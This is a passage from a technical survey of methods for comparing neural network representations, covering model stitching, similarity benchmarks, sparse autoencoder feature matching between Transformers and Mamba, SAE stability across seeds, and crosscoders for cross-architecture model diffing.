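Later work has cast doubt on the optimistic reading of a successful stitch. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one model to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise plain colours with no digits. They then stitched the colour model into the digit model, using images in which each digit always had its own background colour. The stitched model was more accurate than the digit model alone.

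Traces of the digits' shapes might have passed through the colour model, so they removed the digits from the stitching images too. This time B was a model trained on greyscale digits, with an accuracy of 99.0%. Stitched to the colour model and tested on plain colours, it reached 100% accuracy at every layer. The map had learned to turn each colour into activations that B would classify as the matching digit.

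Smith and colleagues even replaced A with random numbers, using many noisy copies of one random list per class as the activations. Stitching these into a digit model worked perfectly. Stitching them into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, failed at the first two blocks, but accuracy was 97% to 100% from the third onwards, compared with 76% for the classifier on its own photographs. Stitching a model trained on ten classes of photographs into a birdsong classifier, just before its last layer, gave 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong classifier on its own task.

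Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked because the activations formed well-separated clusters. A linear map can then move each cluster to a place where B gives the desired answer, whatever the cluster originally represented. Accuracy fell when they added more noise, which made the clusters overlap. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly argues that a map only has to produce a small set of activations sufficient for the behaviour, and can ignore the natural variation in B's own activations.

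Unlike the usual procedure, the tests with plain colours, noise and birdsong train the map on pairings that B never learned, such as red with the digit 0. They still count strongly against treating a low penalty as proof of shared information. A high penalty is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no suitable linear map exists or that training failed to find one.

### Training the map on inputs that A cannot tell apart

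One proposed remedy is to train the map to reproduce B's usual output, or B's usual activations at the point where the models join, instead of correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training on the activations, called direct matching, as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behaviour.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that changing the target is not enough to tell two different models apart. They trained one image model on photographs with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class, and stitched it into a model trained on the ordinary photographs. In the deeper layers, the two models looked similar with every target, including direct matching.

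Their own test also changes the training images. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's activations are almost the same as for the photograph. They train the map on these synthetic images, with B's responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched model on real photographs. Suppose A's activations depend only on the coloured pixel. A synthetic image with the right pixel then produces the same activations in A as a photograph of a cat, even if the rest of the image is noise. B does not respond to that image as it would to a cat, so the map never learns to produce B's response to cats.

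With this procedure, similarity between the pixel model and the ordinary model fell to chance, while two ordinary models with different random starts remained much more similar. Balogh and Jelasity had found in 2023 that robust models, which learn from images altered to fool them, were similar to ordinary models under stitching. Using this procedure, Athanasiadis and colleagues instead found clear differences between the two types, with robust models more similar to one another than to ordinary models.

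The test needs a target that depends on B. If the map is trained on the correct labels instead, B's response to the synthetic images is not used, and the pixel model again appears similar. There is no independent measure of true similarity to check the results against, so the case for the test depends on examples where the correct answer seems obvious. All the examples are image classifiers. Synthesising text that leaves a language model's activations unchanged would be a different problem, because text is made of separate tokens that cannot be adjusted gradually.

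### Similarity relative to what a predictor can use

The result of a stitch depends on which maps researchers allow. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this choice part of the definition of similarity. They start with a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. Let $L_Z$ be the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when it predicts the answer $Y$ from activations $Z$, and let $L_0$ be the lowest that any of them can reach without seeing anything. The usable information in $Z$ is the difference:

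$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=L_0-L_Z.$$

In the XOR task, with all four inputs equally likely, the answer has one bit of uncertainty. A linear classifier given the two inputs cannot reduce its average loss below one bit, so the usable information is zero, even though the inputs fully determine the answer. Given the hidden layer of either network instead, the classifier can answer correctly every time, so the usable information is one bit.

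Two sets of activations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer to what the other provides:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_1\to Y\mid Z_2)=I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=0.$$

Almudévar and Ortega prove that, when $\mathcal V$ consists of B's remaining layers with and without the permitted maps, this quantity equals the stitching penalty in cross-entropy loss, with negative penalties counted as zero. Both directions have to be checked. For example, a layer always maps its own input to its output, but it may discard information that the reverse map would need.

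In practice, they score functional similarity as the stitched model's accuracy divided by B's own, and take the lower score of the two directions. They score representational similarity as the share of variance in one model's activations that the best map from the other can explain, and again take the lower score. The two XOR networks have a functional similarity of 1 but a representational similarity of only 1/3, using linear maps with a constant term.

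High representational similarity implies high functional similarity. If each model's activations can be mapped exactly to the other's, and the family of predictors contains every combination of its members, the two models have the same usable information for any task determined by the input. In a related result, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, to bound the error after stitching.

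Almudévar and Ortega tested the relationship on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that the stitched model kept more than 95% of B's accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with low similarity also passed that threshold. Two models can encode the same task-relevant information and differ in what else they encode about the image.

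Functional similarity therefore depends on the task as much as on the map. When the same networks had to sort images into 20 broad groups instead of 100 classes, functional similarity was almost always higher. Smith and colleagues' colour and digit models would count as functionally similar on images where the colour always matches the digit, because either cue gives the full answer. The dispute over such cases is partly about whether "similar" should mean that the models have the same answer available or that they get it from the same evidence.

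Unrestricted linear maps always gave higher representational similarity than maps limited to rotation and scaling. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked the similarity measured with rotation-and-scaling maps, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91. Almudévar and Ortega did not test Transformers or compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one, so it is unknown how well these relationships hold across very different designs.

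### One function with many hidden representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how far representation and function can come apart. They study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h.$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations $h$ but leaves the output the same for every input, because

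$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1.$$

The three networks below all add two numbers, $\hat y=x_1+x_2$. The first copies the inputs into its hidden units and adds them at the end. The second applies $Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so its first hidden unit already holds the sum. The third does the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

| Network | Hidden activations for (1, 0) | Hidden activations for (0, 1) | Cosine similarity of the two | Output for each |
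|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the inputs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| After applying $Q$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | (0.84, 0) | (0.84, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A method that compares how networks arrange inputs would find differences among all three, even though they compute the same function. A linear stitch between the first two would have no penalty, because the stitch can undo $Q$.

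Braun and colleagues call the third kind of solution task-specific, because the training data determine how similar the activations for any two inputs must be. The first two are task-agnostic, since many other arrangements would work equally well. The distinction affects linear predictivity. The first network's activations predict the third's exactly, but the third's contain only the sum, so they cannot predict the first's.

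To see how much this matters, they let the weights of several networks drift at random while keeping each network's function fixed, then measured linear predictivity between the networks. Pairs with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but whether each network's solution was task-agnostic or task-specific had a larger effect. Task-agnostic activations often predicted those of a network with a different function well, while task-specific activations predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the function was the same. A high score could therefore just mean that the predicting network had kept a lot of information about its inputs.

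Nonlinear networks can also differ in their hidden activations and still make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a digit classifier and then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class as before for every image in the training set.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme example, and the proof does not show how often trained networks differ this much. In the linear case, the solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights must be task-specific, but a solution can perform well on new data or resist noisy inputs without being task-specific. Training often leads to small weights, which may help explain why separately trained networks look alike. Their similarity would then result from both this tendency of training and the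 function they share.

### How well similarity measures track behaviour

Two benchmarks test whether differences in representation correlate with differences in behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduced the first, now known as GRS. It takes the most accurate of a set of representations on some task as a reference, then records how far each of the others is from it, both in accuracy and according to the similarity measure being tested. A good measure should rank the others in roughly the same order as the differences in accuracy do.

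The measures do well when the differences are large. Across shallow and deep layers of BERT models, CKA had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with differences in probe accuracy. It did worse when Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger change than it does between two random starts, and by then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. The rotation-based Procrustes distance passed the same threshold at about 85%.

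The hardest part of GRS uses 100 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, and tests whether similarity predicts their accuracy on unusual sentences involving antonyms or numbers. No similarity measure in the original study had a rank correlation above 0.25.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four use models or layers that ought to differ in a known way. One of these four trains some models on data with a shortcut that gives away the label. A good measure should rate models as more alike if they rely on the shortcut to the same degree. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process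 graphs. In the shortcut test, it separated the groups of models perfectly for one image network but poorly for BERT.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved several of these results by comparing many layers at once. For each layer, they turn the table of similarities between inputs into probabilities of stepping from one input to another. They multiply the tables for several layers, which favours pairs of inputs connected in all of them, and apply CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, to the products. The following rank correlations are from ReSi's tests of behaviour, where higher is better:

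| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | VGG19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.35 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Linear regression | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Multi-layer CKA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Multi-layer distance correlation | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

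On the hardest part of GRS, multi-layer CKA raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (The published table appears to swap the labels of its two correlation statistics, and these figures follow the original benchmark's labels.)

The gains are uneven and depend on the choice of layers. For accuracy in language models, Khandait and Gerken got the best results with layers spread across the network. For individual outputs, they got the best results with the deepest layers. Someone comparing two new models would not know in advance which selection to trust. Each ReSi correlation in the table comes from the 45 possible pairs of only ten models, which share an architecture and differ only in their random seeds. A measure that does well on these small differences may behave quite differently when comparing a Transformer with a Mamba model.

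## Matching features learned separately in each model

Stitching and similarity scores compare whole layers, so they can show that two layers are alike overall, but not which properties of the input both models represent. For a finer comparison, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on each model to get a dictionary of its features, then look for pairs of features, one from each model, that respond to the same things.

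### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE takes a model's activations for one token, a list of numbers $x$, and rewrites it as a sum of directions from its dictionary. In the version that Wang and colleagues used to compare Pythia with Mamba,

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ determine how strongly feature $i$ responds to $x$, and ReLU turns negative responses into zero. Each feature then adds its own direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat x$, in proportion to its response. The number of features $F$ is much larger than the length of $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

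$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\alpha\sum_{i} f_i(x).$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction and the sum penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each $x$ with few features. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the sum and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

These formulas don't refer to attention heads, MLP neurons or running states, so the same kind of SAE works on a Transformer and a Mamba model. Matching features also avoids the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated properties. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to past tense and commas, and a neuron in another responds to past tense and digits. Their activations would match poorly even though both models represent past tense. If each SAE separates past tense from the rest, the two past-tense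 features can match.

### Matching by correlation

The directions $d_i$ of two different models can't be compared directly, because the models' activation spaces have different axes and often different sizes. Wang and colleagues instead ran the same text through both models, recorded every feature's activation on every token, and computed for each Pythia feature $i$ the highest correlation with any Mamba feature $j$:

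$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \frac{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_{it}-\bar p_i)(m_{jt}-\bar m_j)}{\sigma_{p_i}\,\sigma_{m_j}}.$$

Here $p_{it}$ and $m_{jt}$ are the two features' activations on token $t$, the bars are averages over the $N$ tokens, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Suppose a Pythia feature responds to colours and Mamba has three candidates:

| Feature | the | red | car | and | blue | van | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
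|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, colours | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Mamba A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mamba C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.43 |

The Pythia feature matches Mamba A with a score of 1 because correlation ignores the difference in scale. If Mamba had only B and C, the score would be 0.45, even though B is active on exactly the same words as the Pythia feature. A moderate score can therefore mean that two features share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. The method also works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

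### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) were the first to compare a Transformer, Pythia, with a Mamba model in this way. Pythia is larger, with about 160 million parameters to Mamba's 130 million, mainly because it stores separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block, which made 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, and matched the features over one million tokens of web text.

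The neurons of the two models showed almost no similarity. Even between Transformers that differ only in their training seed, Gurnee and colleagues found counterparts for just 1% to 5% of neurons. The two models' features matched far better, with an average correlation of 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95.

It is hard to tell from 0.74 alone how much the architecture matters. Two SAEs trained on the same activations don't learn identical features, and two Pythia models with different seeds don't learn identical activations. A comparison of Pythia with Mamba includes both kinds of variation as well as the change of architecture, so Wang and colleagues measured them separately:

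| Pythia's features matched with those of | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with retrained SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining only the SAEs leaves the score 0.19 short of a perfect match. Retraining Pythia as well lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. Wang and colleagues also compared the scores feature by feature and found that for more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model.

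The subtraction is only approximate. Each Pythia feature has 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba's 24 SAEs, twice as many as in the second Pythia model, and a larger pool tends to raise the best score. The result may therefore slightly understate the effect of architecture. Matching Mamba's features to Pythia's gave even higher scores despite the smaller pool, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having more low-level features. A repeat with RWKV, another design that carries a running state, gave similar but slightly lower results.

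Matching features also tended to sit at similar relative depths. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a feature from layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba. Features seem to develop from simple to complex in a similar order in both models.

The best matches, however, were mostly simple features. Those with correlations close to 1 typically responded to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. GPT-4o's complexity ratings showed the same trend. Both models receive the same tokens, so any model that represents its current token could contain a matching feature for a comma. The many near-perfect matches are therefore weaker evidence of shared processing than they appear. Subtracting the score for the second Pythia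 model helps correct for this, because simple features score highly in both comparisons.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched 12,288 Mamba features with Pythia's over ten million tokens. It scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The best matches scored 0.234 to 0.411. At 0.4, two features that are each active on 100 tokens share about 57 of them. The models look much less similar here than in the earlier result, but Jaccard similarity counts a barely active feature as fully active, and the paper acknowledges that no established baseline exists for such scores. Without a comparison between two Pythia models, nobody can tell whether 0.4 is low for this measure.

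### Matching in larger models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues matched features between larger Transformers, including Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then tested whether the matched features relate to one another similarly in both models. For instance, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should be close in the other. This applies the earlier comparison of arrangements to features instead of inputs.

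The researchers first discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. They also discarded pairs of features where the tokens that activated them most strongly had no keyword in common, and cases where several features shared one match. For a middle layer of each Gemma model, the remaining pairs scored 0.70 on a version of canonical correlation analysis, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. The score on representational similarity analysis (RSA) was 0.195, also far above chance but much lower. RSA is sensitive to stretching, so the two sets of features seem to match well only after stretching.

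Groups of features with related meanings also matched across models. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 when correctly paired and 0.15 when shuffled. But the filters usually kept only about 10% to 30% of the pairs, and they kept just 7% for two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each. The results are good evidence that some features have counterparts in models of different sizes, but they provide little evidence about the majority, which the filters removed.

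### How many features return after retraining

The retrained SAEs in the Pythia and Mamba study averaged 0.81, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. Both SAEs describe the same activations, so Paulo and Belrose could compare feature directions by cosine similarity. They looked for the best one-to-one pairing of features using $w_i$ and again using $d_i$, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

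Only 42% of the features were shared. In a much larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. About 35% of the features in one SAE of Pythia-160M appeared in none of eight other SAEs of the same model.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, partly because an average correlation counts partial matches and a cut-off does not. Wang and colleagues also used ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed this difference on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how often each feature reappears when an SAE is trained again, counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. They called features stable if they reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if they reappeared at most 5% of the time.

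| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionary in this comparison gave the worst reconstruction. In the main experiment, which used 96 TopK SAEs, features had an average chance of about 75% of reappearing. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it leveled off at about 8%.

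An SAE's settings can matter even more than its type. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) retrained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. About 64% of features reappeared in both other runs with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$ and almost none with $k=256$. Most features at $k=256$ were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% reappeared.

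Unstable features tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Deleting stable features also did more damage than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable features more often responded to whole words, phrases or grammatical constructions.

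Yet unstable features are not just noise, because those from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

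Researchers disagree about whether this is evidence against a true dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of basic features does exist and that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different text datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features.

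The two sets of results are compatible. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, and two dictionaries of 131,072 features could share all of those and still differ in most of their other entries. The theory explains why common features persist, but it needs a test of whether the rare features, which now fail to match, also become consistent as dictionaries grow.

### Features that match in direction but not in use

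Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still be active on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have exactly the same dictionary, reconstruct activations equally well and still use different features for the same input. For example, suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, but it is also about 0.71 times the sum of the last two. Each pair can reconstruct the activation exactly, although the pairs have no feature in common.

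In TopK SAEs of Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%. Agreement is much better among stable features. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of a stable feature and its match in another run.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model. In two vision models, Li removed a feature, separately removed the matching feature learned by another sparse autoencoder (SAE), and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled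 the matches, or when Li kept every direction but swapped the weights that determine when each feature is active, even though the directions then agreed perfectly.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes a rotation of axes between separate training runs of a model. Because of this rotation, an SAE from one run can fail to reconstruct the other run's activations even when the directions in the two runs' SAEs agree. Rotating the activations first brought the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 at Pythia-70m's internal layers.

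### When a feature seems to be missing

Unstable dictionaries weaken claims that a model lacks a feature most of all. Of two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same model, one had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had nothing close to it. If the two SAEs had come from different models, a researcher might have concluded that only one of the models represents such abbreviations.

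Suppose a second model has all 1,000 features in the first model's dictionary. If they reappeared at the average rate that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2, a single SAE trained on the second model would miss about 250 of them. Training more SAEs would recover some of these. A feature that reappears half the time has a 3% chance of being absent from all of five SAEs, compared with 77% for a feature that reappears 5% of the time.

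The number of unmatched features between two models means little unless we also know how many go unmatched between a model and a retrained copy of itself. If 40% of Pythia's features had no match in Mamba and 35% had none in a retrained Pythia, architecture could explain at most a small part of the 40%. A researcher can also train a probe on the second model's activations to predict where a particular feature of the first model is active. If the probe succeeds, the second model carries that information, even if its SAE has split the information among several features.

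Retraining many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but a single run gives some indication of which features are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six simple statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

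Other researchers are trying to make the dictionaries themselves more consistent. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder's single step with a separate optimisation for each input. Their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six types of SAE, and their feature activations were 35.9% more consistent. Such gains need careful checking, however. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the stability of one earlier method to both runs starting with the same dictionary, so their agreement at the end did not show that training had brought them together. Another approach trains one dictionary on both models at once, which removes the need to match features afterwards.

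## Learning one feature dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features from two or more models at once. Each feature has a direction in every model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and researchers first used it to compare language models with their fine-tuned versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply it to language models with different architectures.

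### How a crosscoder works

The two models have to read the same text, but they may split it into different tokens. For example, one model may read "1989" as a single token while the other reads "198" and then "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both lists of tokens together. When two tokens don't match, they add the next token on whichever side has less text, until both sides spell the same string. They keep only the activations at the last token on each side, "1989" and "9" in this example, because each model has then read the whole string. The procedure aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts. Most of the failures were chats containing unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

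Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the two models' activations for an aligned piece of text. Leaving out constant offsets, the crosscoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(\tfrac12(E^Ax^A+E^Bx^B)\big),\qquad \hat x^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B.$$

Each model has its own encoder, $E^A$ or $E^B$, and the crosscoder averages their outputs. BatchTopK then keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ features are active per token on average. The activation $f_j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction, $d_j^A$ or $d_j^B$. Training adjusts the encoders and directions to minimise

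$$\|x^A-\hat x^A\|^2+\|x^B-\hat x^B\|^2.$$

To see whether a feature belongs to both models, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_j^A=\frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}.$$

If a feature for past tense has the direction (3, 4) in model A and (0, 5, 0) in model B, both directions have length 5. The relative norm, which is A's length divided by the sum of both lengths, is then 0.5, which marks the feature as shared. If B's direction were (0, 0.1, 0) instead, the relative norm would be 0.98 and the feature would look exclusive to A.

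### Why training favours shared features

The training objective adds up the errors of both models, and BatchTopK limits how many features can be active. Training can therefore favor a shared feature over one exclusive to a single model, even when the exclusive feature would reduce that model's error more. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two competing features. The shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other, so training favors the shared one.

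The preference is visible in practice. Crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on artificial data learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder kept some connection to both models. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen had 0.17. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off to get a list of exclusive features from such a crosscoder.

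### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. Minder and colleagues studied it by comparing the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They began with the original type of crosscoder, which doesn't limit the number of active features but adds a penalty to the objective:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

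This penalty can erase a feature from one model, an effect called complete shrinkage. As a simplified example, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and really contributes a length of $a$ to a model's activations. Training picks the length $d$ that minimises $(a-d)^2+\mu d$, so $d=a-\mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu=0.3$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.85, while a contribution of 0.1 in the base model shrinks to zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

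The penalty also allows what Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, in which two exclusive features replace one shared feature. Suppose a concept has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model:

| Dictionary | Penalty, divided by $\mu$ | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 2(1 + 1) = 4 | 1 |
| One feature for each model | 2(1 + 0) + 2(0 + 1) = 4 | 2 |

The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so training with that penalty does not favor the shared feature. BatchTopK does favor it, because it limits the number of active features. It also puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction, so a direction is less likely to shrink to zero.

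To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they find how much of its chat direction best explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They then repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

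Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder labelled far fewer, but most of those passed. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. They split the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features into two halves by relative norm. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' outputs, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other, but ranking its features by latent scaling instead of relative norm worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

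Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, adding what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding all its features. A crosscoder also doesn't show whether the chat model has learned a new feature or now uses an old one on different inputs.

Minder and colleagues also tried removing the preference for shared features by selecting the active features separately for each model. More features then looked exclusive to one model, but decoupling increased too, and the number that passed the test did not increase. The preference hides some real differences, but it also seems to prevent false ones.

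### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken remove the preference in another way. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into features for model A alone, $I_A$, features for model B alone, $I_B$, and shared features, $I_S$. Its objective is

$$\Big\|x^A-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! f_j\,d_j^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_j\,d_j^B\Big\|^2+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{aux}},$$

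where the last term revives features that have stopped being active. A feature in $I_A$ takes no input from B and contributes nothing to B's reconstruction, so it doesn't have to compete with features that help both models.

They first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made about 51 of them exclusive to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they transformed all of B's concepts with one random linear map and a shift. They then trained on 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

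The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or an earlier variant that sets aside some features as shared. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic case. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which represented shared concepts while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these extra false positives in safety audits because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

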